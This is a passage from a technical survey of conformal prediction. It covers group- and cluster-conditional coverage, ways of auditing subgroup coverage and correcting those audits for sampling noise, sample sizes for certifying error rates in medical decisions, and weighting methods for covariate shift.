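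Zhou and Sesia tested AFCP on simulated patients with six possible diagnoses. The model did worse on patients labelled "Blue", who made up 10% of the population. Colour, age and region formed 40 combinations, so with 1,000 calibration cases each Blue combination had only about five. Calibrating within every combination therefore gave Blue patients very large prediction sets. AFCP achieved valid coverage for them with sets that were, on average, not much larger than those from pooled calibration. With only 100 calibration cases, about ten of them Blue, AFCP often selected no attribute, and coverage for Blue patients fell slightly below the target.

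### Groups learned from a representation

Selecting a single attribute can miss a group defined by a combination of attributes. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does badly on white women and Black men. If these groups make up half of each race and half of each sex, neither attribute reveals the problem on its own. A version of AFCP that selects two attributes may not help, because it chooses them one at a time and neither race nor sex stands out at the first step.

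FaReG trains a neural network to compress the features into a shorter representation and use it to give each calibration case a probability of belonging to a poorly covered group. Training looks for the group with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum group size. FaReG then draws 20 to 100 random versions of the group, calibrates on each one, and combines the resulting prediction sets with the pooled set.

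Xu and colleagues compared FaReG with the two-attribute version of AFCP on data where they had made the labels of certain subgroups harder to predict. The target was 90%, and the results are averages over ten runs:

| Data | Coverage of hard group, AFCP / FaReG | Labels per set, AFCP / FaReG |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients, six possible diagnoses | 84.9% / 90.1% | 2.68 / 2.74 |
| US census incomes, four possible brackets | 83.9% / 89.8% | 3.17 / 3.31 |

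On the simulated patients, FaReG raised coverage by about five percentage points while barely increasing set size. The income result is less useful in practice, because prediction sets that average 3.3 of the four brackets give almost no information about a person's income.

Xu and colleagues state that FaReG has the same guarantee as AFCP for more complex groups, but their proof doesn't establish this. It relies on AFCP's theorem and assumes that the algorithm can find the group an ideal selection would have chosen. They argue that FaReG satisfies this assumption because its network can represent more groups. But AFCP's proof depends on treating the new case like the calibration cases, which is why AFCP tries every placeholder label for it. FaReG learns its groups from the calibration cases alone. A more flexible network doesn't restore this exchangeability and gives the algorithm more ways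 to fit chance patterns in the scores.

Coverage may still be adequate in practice, because the published formula for the final set includes the set from every random version of the group, whether or not the new case belongs to it. Prediction sets that use the same score are nested, so combining them amounts to using the highest threshold for everyone. This would protect the hard group in the same way as raising the pooled target. Overall coverage was about 94% in both tests, which is consistent with this explanation.

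### Subpopulations as parts of a mixture

All these methods look for groups where the model does badly. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, start from the population instead, and assume that each person comes from one of k hidden subpopulations, each with its own distribution of features, such as a normal distribution. A person's features make some subpopulations more likely than others.

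Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of coming from subpopulation A and a 40% chance of coming from B. If the prediction for this patient is wrong, hard membership assigns the whole error to A, the more likely source, while probabilistic membership assigns 0.6 of the error to A and 0.4 to B. Hard membership is the usual practice in clustering, but it ignores the uncertainty and can hide errors in a small subpopulation whose members mostly resemble a larger one. With probabilistic membership, the expected error assigned to A, divided by A's share of the population, equals the average error among people who really come from A, even though nobody can identify them. This requires that, given the features, the outcome does not depend on the subpopulation. The equality would fail if, for example, an unmeasured genetic difference between the subpopulations affected the outcome.

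Dai and colleagues prove guarantees for calibrated probabilities rather than prediction sets. A forecaster is calibrated if yes-or-no outcomes occur about as often as it predicts, for example in about 30% of the cases where it gives a 30% chance. Cases arrive one at a time over T rounds, and the theorems bound the calibration error that can accumulate in each subpopulation.

The obvious method is to spend the first T′ of T rounds learning the clusters and then calibrate within each one. The share of cases in the wrong cluster falls in proportion to 1/√T′, so the total error is roughly T′ + T/√T′. The best choice of T′ makes this proportional to T^(2/3). Dai and colleagues instead build a finite collection that approximates every plausible clustering and keep the predictions calibrated for all of them at once. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total error then grows as √T, which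 over a million rounds is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

Clustering first also requires well-separated subpopulations, while the bound for the combined method doesn't depend on separation. Giving a guarantee for every subpopulation can therefore be easier than identifying who belongs to each one. Dai and colleagues mention conformal prediction for cases that arrive one at a time as a possible extension, but they don't prove a coverage guarantee for prediction sets.

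## How coverage in each region is checked

To check coverage in each region, someone has to count how often the prediction sets miss the true label on test cases that weren't used for training, clustering or calibration. The check is needed because a coverage proof doesn't establish that its assumptions hold or that the clusters separate the groups that matter.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, give an example with photographs of birds. In the training images, waterbirds nearly always appear over water. With a single threshold, an ordinary model's prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. These birds made up only 2.5% of the calibration images. A clustering algorithm could have grouped them with other birds, and most of the undercoverage would then have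 remained.

### Four measures of uneven coverage

The simplest audit divides the test cases into clusters and measures the coverage in each. The weighted coverage gap averages the distances from the target, counting each cluster in proportion to its size:

Σ_g (n_g/n) · |c_g − (1 − α)|,

where n_g of the n test cases fall in cluster g, and c_g is the coverage there. Suppose 1,000 test cases consist of 800 easy and 200 hard cases from the earlier example, and a pooled threshold covers 98% and 57% of them. The gap is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 33, or 13 percentage points. An unweighted average would be 20.5 points, because the small cluster would count as much as the large one.

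The gap doesn't show whether coverage is too high or too low. Here, half of the 13 points comes from easy cases that have more coverage than they need. The gap also depends on how the clusters are chosen, and would be zero if the clusters split the same cases along an irrelevant feature.

Worst-slab coverage can be measured without clusters. The method ranks the test cases by a weighted sum of their features and finds the band with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a set share of the cases, such as a tenth. It repeats this for many random weightings and reports the lowest coverage found. Zhang and Candès used this kind of search on the crime data. The search works poorly for categorical features, and it can miss low coverage confined to a small region of the input space, because any band through that region also contains many well-covered cases.

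Size-stratified coverage groups the test cases by the size of their prediction sets and measures coverage in each group. This is convenient for images and other inputs that are hard to divide into meaningful regions, and it can reveal that small sets miss too often. But it can't reveal uneven coverage when all the sets are the same size, as they are with the absolute error as the score and one pooled threshold. In that case, it would not reveal the 57% coverage of the hard cases.

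Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose a measure called the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). If coverage is 90% at every input, the features contain no information about which cases the prediction sets will miss. A classifier that can predict the misses better than a constant 90% therefore reveals a failure. The version they recommend works as follows for a 90% target:

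1. Mark each test case as covered or missed.
2. Divide the test cases into five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict a case's chance of being covered from its features.
3. Where the classifier predicts a chance below 90%, give each missed case 0.9 points and each covered case −0.1. Where it predicts a chance above 90%, reverse the signs.
4. Average the points over all test cases.

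If the classifier separated the easy and hard cases perfectly, the hard ones would average 0.43 × 0.9 − 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.33 and the easy ones 0.08. The overall result would be 0.13, equal to the 13-point weighted gap with ideal clusters. A weaker classifier gives a lower result on average, so ERT tends to understate the problem, and a value near zero can just mean that the classifier was poor. ERT can also be split into under-coverage and over-coverage. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) splits its own learned estimate of coverage in the same way.

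Braun and colleagues compared the measures on two methods, using 1,500 simulated test cases with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. The first method gave every case an interval of the same width, and its coverage differed from 90% by 9.8 points on average. The second used the true distribution and had exactly 90% coverage at every input.

| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals |
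|---|---|---|
| ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Weighted coverage gap (k-means clusters) | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage of the worst k-means cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Size-stratified coverage gap | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

Only ERT clearly separated the two methods. Worst-slab coverage gave a false alarm for the perfect intervals and was still unreliable with 50,000 test cases. The k-means audit missed the failure because seven of the eight features were irrelevant, so each cluster mixed easy and hard cases.

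Clusters also did poorly on real data. On eight regression datasets, a partition into clusters recovered an average of 34% of the largest deviation that any classifier found, compared with 69% for LightGBM, a fast tree-based classifier.

For numerical answers, auditors should also avoid grouping cases by the true answer. A valid 90% interval for a normally distributed quantity misses the most extreme values, so a group made up of those values has zero coverage.

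### Sampling noise that looks like a gap

The perfect intervals had a weighted gap of 1.4 points because absolute deviations can't cancel out. If a cluster has n test cases and its true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage differs from 90% by about 0.24/√n on average. That is 2.4 points with 100 cases and 4.8 points with 25. With two or three cases, as in the audit of the car data by Berthier and colleagues, it is about 15 points, so the 13-point gap they measured could be entirely noise. ERT avoids this bias because it scores each classifier on cases it was not trained on, where chance patterns from the training cases don't help.

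Reporting only the worst group makes the bias larger. Octadion and colleagues calculate that if all groups have the intended coverage and their measured coverages have a standard deviation of σ, the lowest measured coverage averages 0.56σ below the target with two groups and 1.03σ below with four. With 25 groups, it is about 2σ below.

For the bird photographs, worst-group coverage below the 90% target does not necessarily mean the method failed. Giving each of the four combinations of bird and background its own threshold raised the worst group's coverage from 51% to 85%. When Octadion and colleagues simulated a valid method with the same group sizes, its worst group averaged 87.0%, close to the observed average of 86.6% over all their models.

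The difference in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered clusters is even noisier. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) uses this measure with ten k-means clusters because it penalises both over-coverage and under-coverage. With 100 test cases per cluster, the measured difference would average about 9 percentage points even if every cluster's true coverage were exactly on target.

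Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, corrects the measured coverage shortfall for noise. The method simulates 40,000 audits in which every group has the same true coverage, using the actual number of test cases in each group. It then subtracts the average shortfall of the worst group in these simulations from the shortfall in the real audit. Boruah applied it to four materials datasets and one house-price dataset, with 50 random splits of each.

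The smallest dataset, on fatigue strength, had only 88 test cases in four groups. Even if coverage had been equal across the groups, chance would have produced a shortfall of 6 to 10 points in the worst group. Noise accounted for 65% of the 9.4-point shortfall under Mondrian calibration and 37% of the 17.7-point shortfall under pooled calibration. The house-price dataset had 4,128 test cases, and noise accounted for only 9% of its 10.8-point shortfall under pooled calibration.

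After the correction, Mondrian calibration still had an excess shortfall of 0.3 to 3.3 points in its own groups. Boruah concludes that no method in the study had exactly even coverage. But the simulation includes only test-set noise, and each group's threshold also varies with the calibration set. By a rough calculation, this variation explains most of the excess, so the result is consistent with the Mondrian guarantee, which averages over calibration sets.

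### Auditing a method on its own clusters

Even meaningless clusters, such as the ten groups based on record numbers, should pass an audit of coverage within those clusters. Such an audit can detect a programming error or a change in the population, but it can't show whether the clusters separate easy cases from hard ones.

Boruah's experiment shows how much this kind of audit can miss. Mondrian calibration used four groups, based on quartiles of the model's predictions. Boruah audited it on those quartiles and then split each quartile in two. On the three larger datasets, the worst-group shortfall after subtracting noise was:

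| Dataset | Test cases | Audit on the four calibration groups | Audit on eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gaps of materials | 921 | 1.0 points | 7.4 points |
| California house prices | 4,128 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Superconductor temperatures | 4,253 | 0.6 points | 8.5 points |

Coverage was uneven within the quartiles because all cases in a quartile share one threshold. The two smaller datasets showed no clear failure on eight groups, but they had too little data to reveal one. Some groups in the fatigue data contained a single test case.

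Berthier and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate k-means clusters for their audit. They used 25 clusters and repeated the audit with 10 and 50, so their findings don't depend on one number of clusters. Boruah recommends that any report of subgroup coverage include the expected noise, the method's overall coverage, and how fine the audit groups are compared with the calibration groups.

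### How many test cases a certificate needs

A hospital may want to certify that the error rate in a cluster is below some limit. Suppose it finds no errors in n test cases. If the true error rate were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%. In general, the hospital needs

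n = ⌈log η / log(1 − δ)⌉

cases, where δ is the error rate to rule out and η is the accepted chance of a false certificate.

With 25 clusters, the hospital makes 25 claims, and each is another chance to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides η by the number of claims, which keeps the chance of any false certificate at or below 5%. Each cluster then has η = 0.002:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases for one cluster | Cases for each of 25 clusters | Total for 25 clusters |
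|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 122 | 3,050 |
| 1% | 299 | 619 | 15,475 |

These numbers apply only when there are no errors. A single error raises the minimum for the 5% claim from 59 cases to 93. Even a model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 cases.

True coverage also has to be higher than the rate being certified. If coverage in a cluster is exactly 90%, a test at 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of certifying that it is above 90%, however many cases the hospital uses. To have an 80% chance of certifying that the same cluster's coverage is above 85%, the hospital needs roughly 300 test cases in the cluster, or nearly 700 if it corrects for testing 25 clusters.

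A hospital without spare labelled cases can get a weaker check from the calibration set. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the Beta law to calculate an interval for the realised coverage of each group, with a correction so that all the intervals hold simultaneously. With 25 clusters, 100 calibration cases in each and a 90% target, the 95% intervals run from about 79% to 97%. These intervals are valid only if the population has not changed and patients are independent, and they don't apply to groups that cut across the clusters.

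### Certifying decisions about severe cases

A prediction set can contain the right diagnosis and still lead to the wrong treatment. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, focus on severe-action errors, in which a patient with a severe condition gets a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. They measure the rate among severe cases only, so a large number of healthy patients can't hide the errors. Their method, Harm-Constrained Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (HC-ROCP), uses an already trained classifier and works as follows:

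1. Clinicians list the possible actions, the cost of each action for each diagnosis, the severe diagnoses, and the actions that would be harmful for them.
2. Each possible set of diagnoses is linked to the action with the lowest worst-case cost. This cost depends mainly on the diagnoses in the set, but the worst diagnosis outside it has a weight of 5% if it would cost more.
3. For each image, HC-ROCP picks the set that minimises the worst-case cost, minus β times the probability that the set contains the true diagnosis. If the set leads to a harmful action, it adds a penalty of γ times the probability of a severe diagnosis. Each pair of values for β and γ defines a policy.
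4. One third of the calibration data fixes the list of candidate policies. Another third tests whether each policy's coverage is at least 95%, and the rest tests whether its severe-action error rate is within the allowed budget.
5. Among the policies that pass both tests, HC-ROCP selects the one with the lowest average cost and certifies it.

The tests use Clopper–Pearson limits, which extend the zero-error formula to any number of errors. For M policies and G groups of severe cases, including the group of all severe cases, each test uses η = 0.05/(M(1 + G)). If no policy passes, HC-ROCP reports the best available one and labels its results as only descriptive. It also tests each severe diagnosis separately and does not certify any that fails, even if the overall claim passes.

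Li and Yu tested HC-ROCP on existing images from three medical settings, with costs set by five clinicians. The error rates below are averages over ten random splits of the calibration data, and the last column gives the minimum number of severe cases for the overall claim if there are no errors:

| Setting | Harmful action for severe cases | Severe-action errors, without / with harm penalty | Severe cases available | Severe cases needed at 5% / 1% |
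|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | No action | 4.68% / 0.54% | 366 | 242 / 1,233 |
| ISIC 2019 skin images | Routine follow-up | 1.84% / 0.66% | 344 | 199 / 1,015 |
| APTOS retina photographs | Routine rescreening | 0% / 0% | 65 | 180 / 918 |

With a 5% budget, HC-ROCP certified the overall claims for the chest X-rays and the skin images, as well as the claim for melanoma, which had 302 test cases. It did not certify the claim for squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, because 42 cases without an error left an upper limit of 21.6%. Even without the correction for multiple tests, 42 cases would have been too few, since a single claim needs 59. The retina photographs also failed, with an upper limit of 13.2% despite no errors in 65 severe cases.

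With a 1% budget, HC-ROCP certified nothing, because no setting had enough severe cases to pass even with zero errors. This is partly due to the number of policies. For the chest X-rays, testing 2,394 policies five times each requires η to be about 0.000004, which raises the minimum to 1,233 severe cases. Testing a single policy would lower the minimum to 459, still more than the 366 available. The selected policy also made two errors in those 366 cases, so its upper limit would be about 1.7% even without correcting for multiple tests.

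Reducing severe-action errors on the chest X-rays raised the average loss of the decisions from 0.39 to 1.18, compared with 2.94 for always choosing the safe action. The result also depended on the clinicians' loss values. When Li and Yu halved the losses for harmful actions in severe cases, the error rate rose to about 3%, and no policy met the 1% limit, even on its raw error rate.

In the other two settings, always choosing the safe action worked better than HC-ROCP. It led to no severe-action errors and had a lower average cost (1.25 compared with 1.53 for the skin images, and 1.42 compared with 1.71 for the retina photographs). The policy certified for the skin images at 5% also didn't use the harm penalty. The testing procedure is therefore more convincing than the method for building policies.

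The same tests would work for learned clusters fixed before testing, but only severe cases count towards the minimum sample size. With one policy and one claim for each of 25 clusters, a 5% budget requires at least 122 severe cases per cluster. If one patient in five has a severe condition, as in the skin images, each cluster needs about 610 labelled patients, for a total of more than 15,000.

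## What happens when the population changes

A cluster's 90% guarantee holds only while new cases in the cluster come from the same population as its calibration cases. That population can change when a hospital replaces scanners, adopts new treatments or starts to see different patients. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

The mix of clusters can change. In the earlier example, a fifth of cases are hard, and the pooled threshold covers 98% of easy cases and 57% of hard ones. If the hard share rises to 50%, the pooled threshold's overall coverage falls from 90% to 78%. Separate thresholds still cover 90% of cases in each region, and therefore 90% overall, whatever the mix.

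The inputs within a cluster can also change. Suppose the clustering missed the difference between easy and hard cases, so that each cluster contains four easy cases for every hard one. If hard cases grow to half of one cluster, its coverage falls to 78%, even though it has its own threshold. Clusters that group cases with similar errors are less vulnerable to such changes, because the same threshold suits all their members.

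The relation between inputs and outcomes can change, for example when a new drug makes recovery less predictable. If the standard deviation of the errors in the hard region grows from 3 to 4, the region's own threshold of 4.93 covers only 78% of its cases, and the pooled threshold covers only 45%. Clustering can't restore the lost coverage, because the calibration scores come from before the change.

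Finally, some new cases may not resemble any cluster. K-means assigns every case to the nearest centre, however far away it is. If cases with a standard deviation of 6 are assigned to the easy cluster, its threshold of 1.64 covers only 22% of them. If they make up a tenth of that cluster, the cluster's overall coverage drops to 83%.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Statisticians call a change covariate shift when the inputs change but each input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. This describes a new mix of clusters, and usually new inputs within a cluster. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for it with weighted conformal prediction:

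1. For each input x, find the density ratio w(x), which says how much more common x is in the new population than in the old one.
2. Give each calibration score a weight of w(x) at its own input. Add an infinite score with the new case's weight.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest score where the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total.

Under covariate shift, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its density ratio, so the proof is the usual rank argument with unequal probabilities. If the user knows the ratio, coverage in the new population is at least 1 − α at any sample size.

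When the hard share rises from 20% to 50%, each easy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard case a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With plenty of data, the threshold rises from 2.37 to 3.84:

| Calibration | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Coverage, overall | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, old threshold | 98% | 57% | 78% | 4.7 |
| Pooled, reweighted | over 99.9% | 80% | 90% | 7.7 |
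| Separate thresholds | 90% | 90% | 90% | 6.6 |

Weighting restores the average over the new population, but the hard cases still have lower coverage than the easy ones.

In practice, the user has to estimate the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell unlabelled new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five features, and created a shift by resampling the test cases. Over 5,000 repetitions with a 90% target, the shift lowered the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and to 91.0% with a ratio estimated by either logistic regression or a random forest.

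This test was favourable because it had only five features and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forest gave some inputs a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

### How many cases remain after weighting

Uneven weights leave fewer useful calibration cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective number is

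n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

With 1,000 calibration cases and the weights above, n_eff is 640. If ten cases each counted 100 times as much as each of the others, n_eff would be 39. In the wing-section experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues reran ordinary calibration without a shift, using only n_eff cases, and the spread in coverage closely matched the spread under weighting.

The rule can be too optimistic when the intervals miss mostly heavily weighted cases. In the example, nearly all the misses after reweighting are hard cases. A direct calculation gives realised coverage a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, the same as with roughly 420 unweighted cases, rather than the 640 that the rule gives. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses this variation between calibration sets mathematically.

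As with PCP, a new case gets an infinite interval (one that contains every possible answer) if its weight exceeds a share α of the total. With 1,000 calibration cases of average weight 1 and a 90% target, this happens when the new case's weight is above about 111.

### Weighting whole clusters

Estimating a density ratio is hard for images or genetic measurements, but sometimes a simpler variable accounts for the whole change. For genetic measurements, Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ancestry. If only the mix of ancestries changes, the ratio of new to old ancestry shares is enough. Cluster shares can be used the same way when only the mix of clusters changes.

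Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study this case. If cluster k has n_k calibration cases and makes up a share q_k of the new population, each of its calibration scores gets a weight of q_k/n_k. The threshold is the score where the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. The method can be used without identifying a new case's cluster, so a second hospital could send its cluster shares without any patient records.

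Coverage in the new population is at least

1 − α − max_k (q_k/n_k).

If the calibration set has 800 easy and 200 hard cases and half of the new population is hard, the guarantee can weaken by up to 0.25 percentage points. If the user estimates the new shares from m unlabelled cases, it can weaken by up to a further 1/(m + 1), or about half a percentage point with 200 cases.

Earlier theory gave much weaker guarantees. A general bound by Lihua Lei and Candès subtracts half the average error in the estimated weights from the guaranteed coverage. For 20 equally common clusters whose shares are estimated from 1,000 cases, that is a loss of about 5.5 percentage points, compared with less than 0.2 points under the new bound.

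Group weighting also works when clusters are far too small to have useful thresholds of their own. If 1,000 calibration cases form 200 equally common clusters of five, every separate threshold at a 90% target is infinite, while group weighting loses at most 0.1 percentage points of coverage. But it gives everyone the same threshold, so its guarantee holds only on average over the new population.

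One cluster with few calibration cases can still lower coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber construct an example in which one group's scores all lie around the threshold. With five equally common groups, an 80% target and a single calibration case in that group, coverage is 70%, however many calibration cases the other groups have. They expect coverage losses in practice to depend more on the average group size than on the smallest.

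They also prove that if clusters with no calibration cases make up more than a share α of the new population, any method that guarantees 1 − α coverage without assumptions must return intervals of infinite average length. At a 90% target, a 5% share of such clusters is tolerable, because covering 94.7% of the other cases is enough to reach 90% overall, even if the intervals miss every case in the unseen clusters.

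When the inputs within clusters also change, weighting by cluster share is not enough. In *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Lee, Jung and Hong (2026) use earlier rounds of a US health survey to predict current LDL cholesterol, which the survey measured only in some years. Their weights combine the change in each subgroup's share with a density ratio for the inputs within it. In their simulations, weighting by group alone could give coverage well below or well above the target. Unlike weighting by group alone, their method requires estimating a density ratio, which is difficult, and error in that estimate weakens the guarantee.

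### Guarding against many shifts at once

Weighting corrects for one shift, which the user has to know or estimate. Gibbs and colleagues give a guarantee for a whole family of shifts. They choose a class F of functions of the input and require

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in F,

where C(X) is the prediction set and 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. If f is never negative, it acts as a set of weights. The equation then says that coverage is exactly 1 − α in a population where each input is f(x) times as common as before, after rescaling. Coverage over a class of functions is therefore the same as coverage under a family of covariate shifts.

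If F contains only constants, the equation gives marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a cluster and 0 elsewhere, the reweighted population is that cluster alone, and the equation gives cluster-conditional coverage. Adding multiples of these cluster indicators produces every possible mix of clusters, so a guarantee for each cluster is equivalent to a guarantee for every mix. This is why separate thresholds were unaffected when the hard share rose to 50%. If F contains every function, the target is pointwise conditional coverage.

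The method replaces the single threshold with a threshold function from the same class, such as a weighted sum of d chosen functions. For each candidate answer, it adds the new case to the calibration set and fits the threshold function by minimising the pinball loss, as PLCP does. With a single threshold, the loss is lowest when misses make up a share α of the cases. With a threshold function, misses make up the same share when cases are weighted by f(x), for every f in the class, apart from cases exactly on the threshold. Because the fit treats the new case like the others, this also holds for the new case on average. Ties and cases on the threshold can only raise coverage, so coverage is at least 1 − α for every non-negative f in the class.

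Using cluster indicators alone is essentially Mondrian calibration. A hospital that expects its patients to get older could add each indicator multiplied by age. The guarantee would then also cover any shift in which the density ratio changes linearly with age inside a cluster. For 20 clusters this takes 40 functions instead of 20, and each added function requires more data. Once there are more functions than cases, the fitted function can pass through every score, and the prediction sets contain every possible answer.

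Including the new case in the fit improved coverage in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues. With one function for every 10 to 20 calibration cases, ordinary quantile regression, which leaves the new case out, had coverage noticeably below the target, while their method stayed close to it.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that the user must specify the family of shifts in advance, which requires precise knowledge of what might change. It also objects that the stronger guarantee can make the prediction sets larger and less useful. Gibbs and colleagues partly answer the first objection with a version for very rich classes of smooth functions. This version no longer guarantees coverage of exactly 1 − α, but it estimates the coverage to expect under any particular shift in the class. In a simulation with two local shifts, these estimates matched the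 measured coverage. The whole approach still assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

### What Kandinsky conformal prediction adds

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* lets the functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. A group could then be "women who have the disease", and a shift could double the share of patients with the disease. Coverage approaches the target under any shift in inputs and outcomes whose density ratio is bounded and lies in the chosen class of functions.

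This includes some changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, but only those the user describes beforehand. It excludes the increase in the hard region's standard deviation from 3 to 4. If the errors are normally distributed, the ratio of the new density to the old grows without limit as the error grows, so the theorem doesn't apply even if the user predicts the change exactly.

The main version fits one threshold function for all new cases instead of refitting for each one, and its guarantee applies to the calibration set actually drawn. The gap between a group's coverage and the target shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the average number of calibration cases per group, which is the best possible rate. But the bound on this gap is too loose to certify coverage for a small cluster. For 20 equally common clusters and 90% confidence, one of the bound's three terms alone exceeds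 100 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases. Reducing that term to 5 points would take about 960,000 cases.

Group membership can also be fractional, which helps when the new data don't record the group. In a test on US incomes, the researchers removed each person's state from the test data and trained a model to estimate it. With 4,000 calibration cases from each of up to 31 states, Kandinsky had the smallest average coverage gap of the methods compared. A second test, on toxic online comments, used 16 overlapping groups defined by which people a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. Kandinsky had the smallest gap with more than about 500 calibration cases per group, but with 250 per group, calibrating separately on toxic and non-toxic comments gave a smaller gap. Both tests drew calibration and test cases from the same population, so they measure coverage within groups, not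 robustness to an unexpected change in the population.

### What unlabelled cases can't reveal

A hospital that adopts a model usually has plenty of its own unlabelled cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that these cases are not enough to find the right threshold for each class when any kind of shift is possible.

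Suppose a disease has high scores on type A scans and low scores on type B scans. At the new hospital, the disease may occur only in patients with type B scans, or it may also occur in some patients with type A scans. The scans look the same in both cases, but the second case requires a higher threshold for the disease. A method that uses no new labels can't distinguish the two cases, so to be valid in both it must include the disease in the prediction sets for many type A scans. This makes the sets unnecessarily large if the first case is true. Collecting more unlabelled scans or randomising the method doesn't help.

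Clusters of inputs have the same problem. In the hard region, the inputs look the same whether the standard deviation of the errors is 3 or 4. A threshold that covers 90% in both cases has to be 6.58, a third higher than necessary if the standard deviation is still 3. Since the standard deviation could also be 5 or 50, no finite threshold is safe without an assumption about how large it can be.

The theorem does not contradict the guarantees for weighted methods, because those assume a link between the old and new populations. It also describes the worst case, so Han and colleagues measured what happens under real shifts. They calibrated on old data with a 90% target, using either a pooled threshold or one threshold per class, and averaged each class's coverage over ten runs. In the table, each cell gives the pooled result followed by the per-class result:

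| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Average of the weakest tenth of classes | Weakest class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88% / 88% | 74% / 81% | 70% / 77% | 3.9 / 4.7 |
| Human actions, different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50% / 49% | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.1% | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 100 | 84% / 82% | 56% / 71% | 39% / 67% | 2.6 / 3.6 |
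| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% / 97% | 82% / 89% | 19% / 86% | 1.6 / 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% / 95% | 87% / 78% | 46% / 62% | 4.9 / 13.9 |

Thresholds for each class often helped, most of all on Office-Home, where one class had only 19% coverage even though overall coverage was 98%. They made almost no difference when the sensor changed. On DomainNet, they helped the weakest class but lowered coverage in the weakest tenth as a whole, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. Han and colleagues point out that one cannot predict from the old thresholds alone which of these outcomes will occur.

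### Detecting a change in one cluster

The hospital can detect a change in the mix of cases without labels by counting how many new cases fall in each cluster. If a cluster's true share is 20%, its share of 200 new cases has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a rise to 50% would be obvious.

To detect a change inside a cluster, the hospital can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in weighted conformal prediction, but using only that cluster's cases. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on held-out cases, the inputs have changed. The change may be harmless, since a new scanner can alter every image without making the model less accurate.

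The hospital can use distance to find cases unlike any cluster. Suppose it measures how far each of a cluster's 99 calibration cases is from the cluster's centre. If nothing has changed, a new case has a 1% chance of being farther out than all 99. If many new cases are that far out, the cluster now includes a kind of patient that its threshold was not meant for, and the hospital can set those cases aside for a doctor.

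The hospital can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only by using labelled cases. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs roughly 60 new labelled cases from a cluster to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that cluster's coverage from 90% to 78%. Monitoring 20 clusters with the same overall false-alarm rate roughly doubles the number of cases needed per cluster. Detecting a fall to 85% takes more than 250 cases even for a single cluster. These figures hold only if coverage was exactly 90% before the change, but a cluster calibrated on 50 cases could easily have started at 86%.

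### What fresh labels buy

Fresh labels also allow the hospital to recalibrate, but with only a few labels per group, the new thresholds can be worse than the old ones. In one experiment on human actions, Han and colleagues replaced each class's old threshold with one calculated from new labels. With 19 labels per class, the new thresholds produced larger prediction sets, and average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7%, compared with 79.3% for the old thresholds. The new thresholds did better than the old ones only at about 42 labels per class, or around 2,500 in total.

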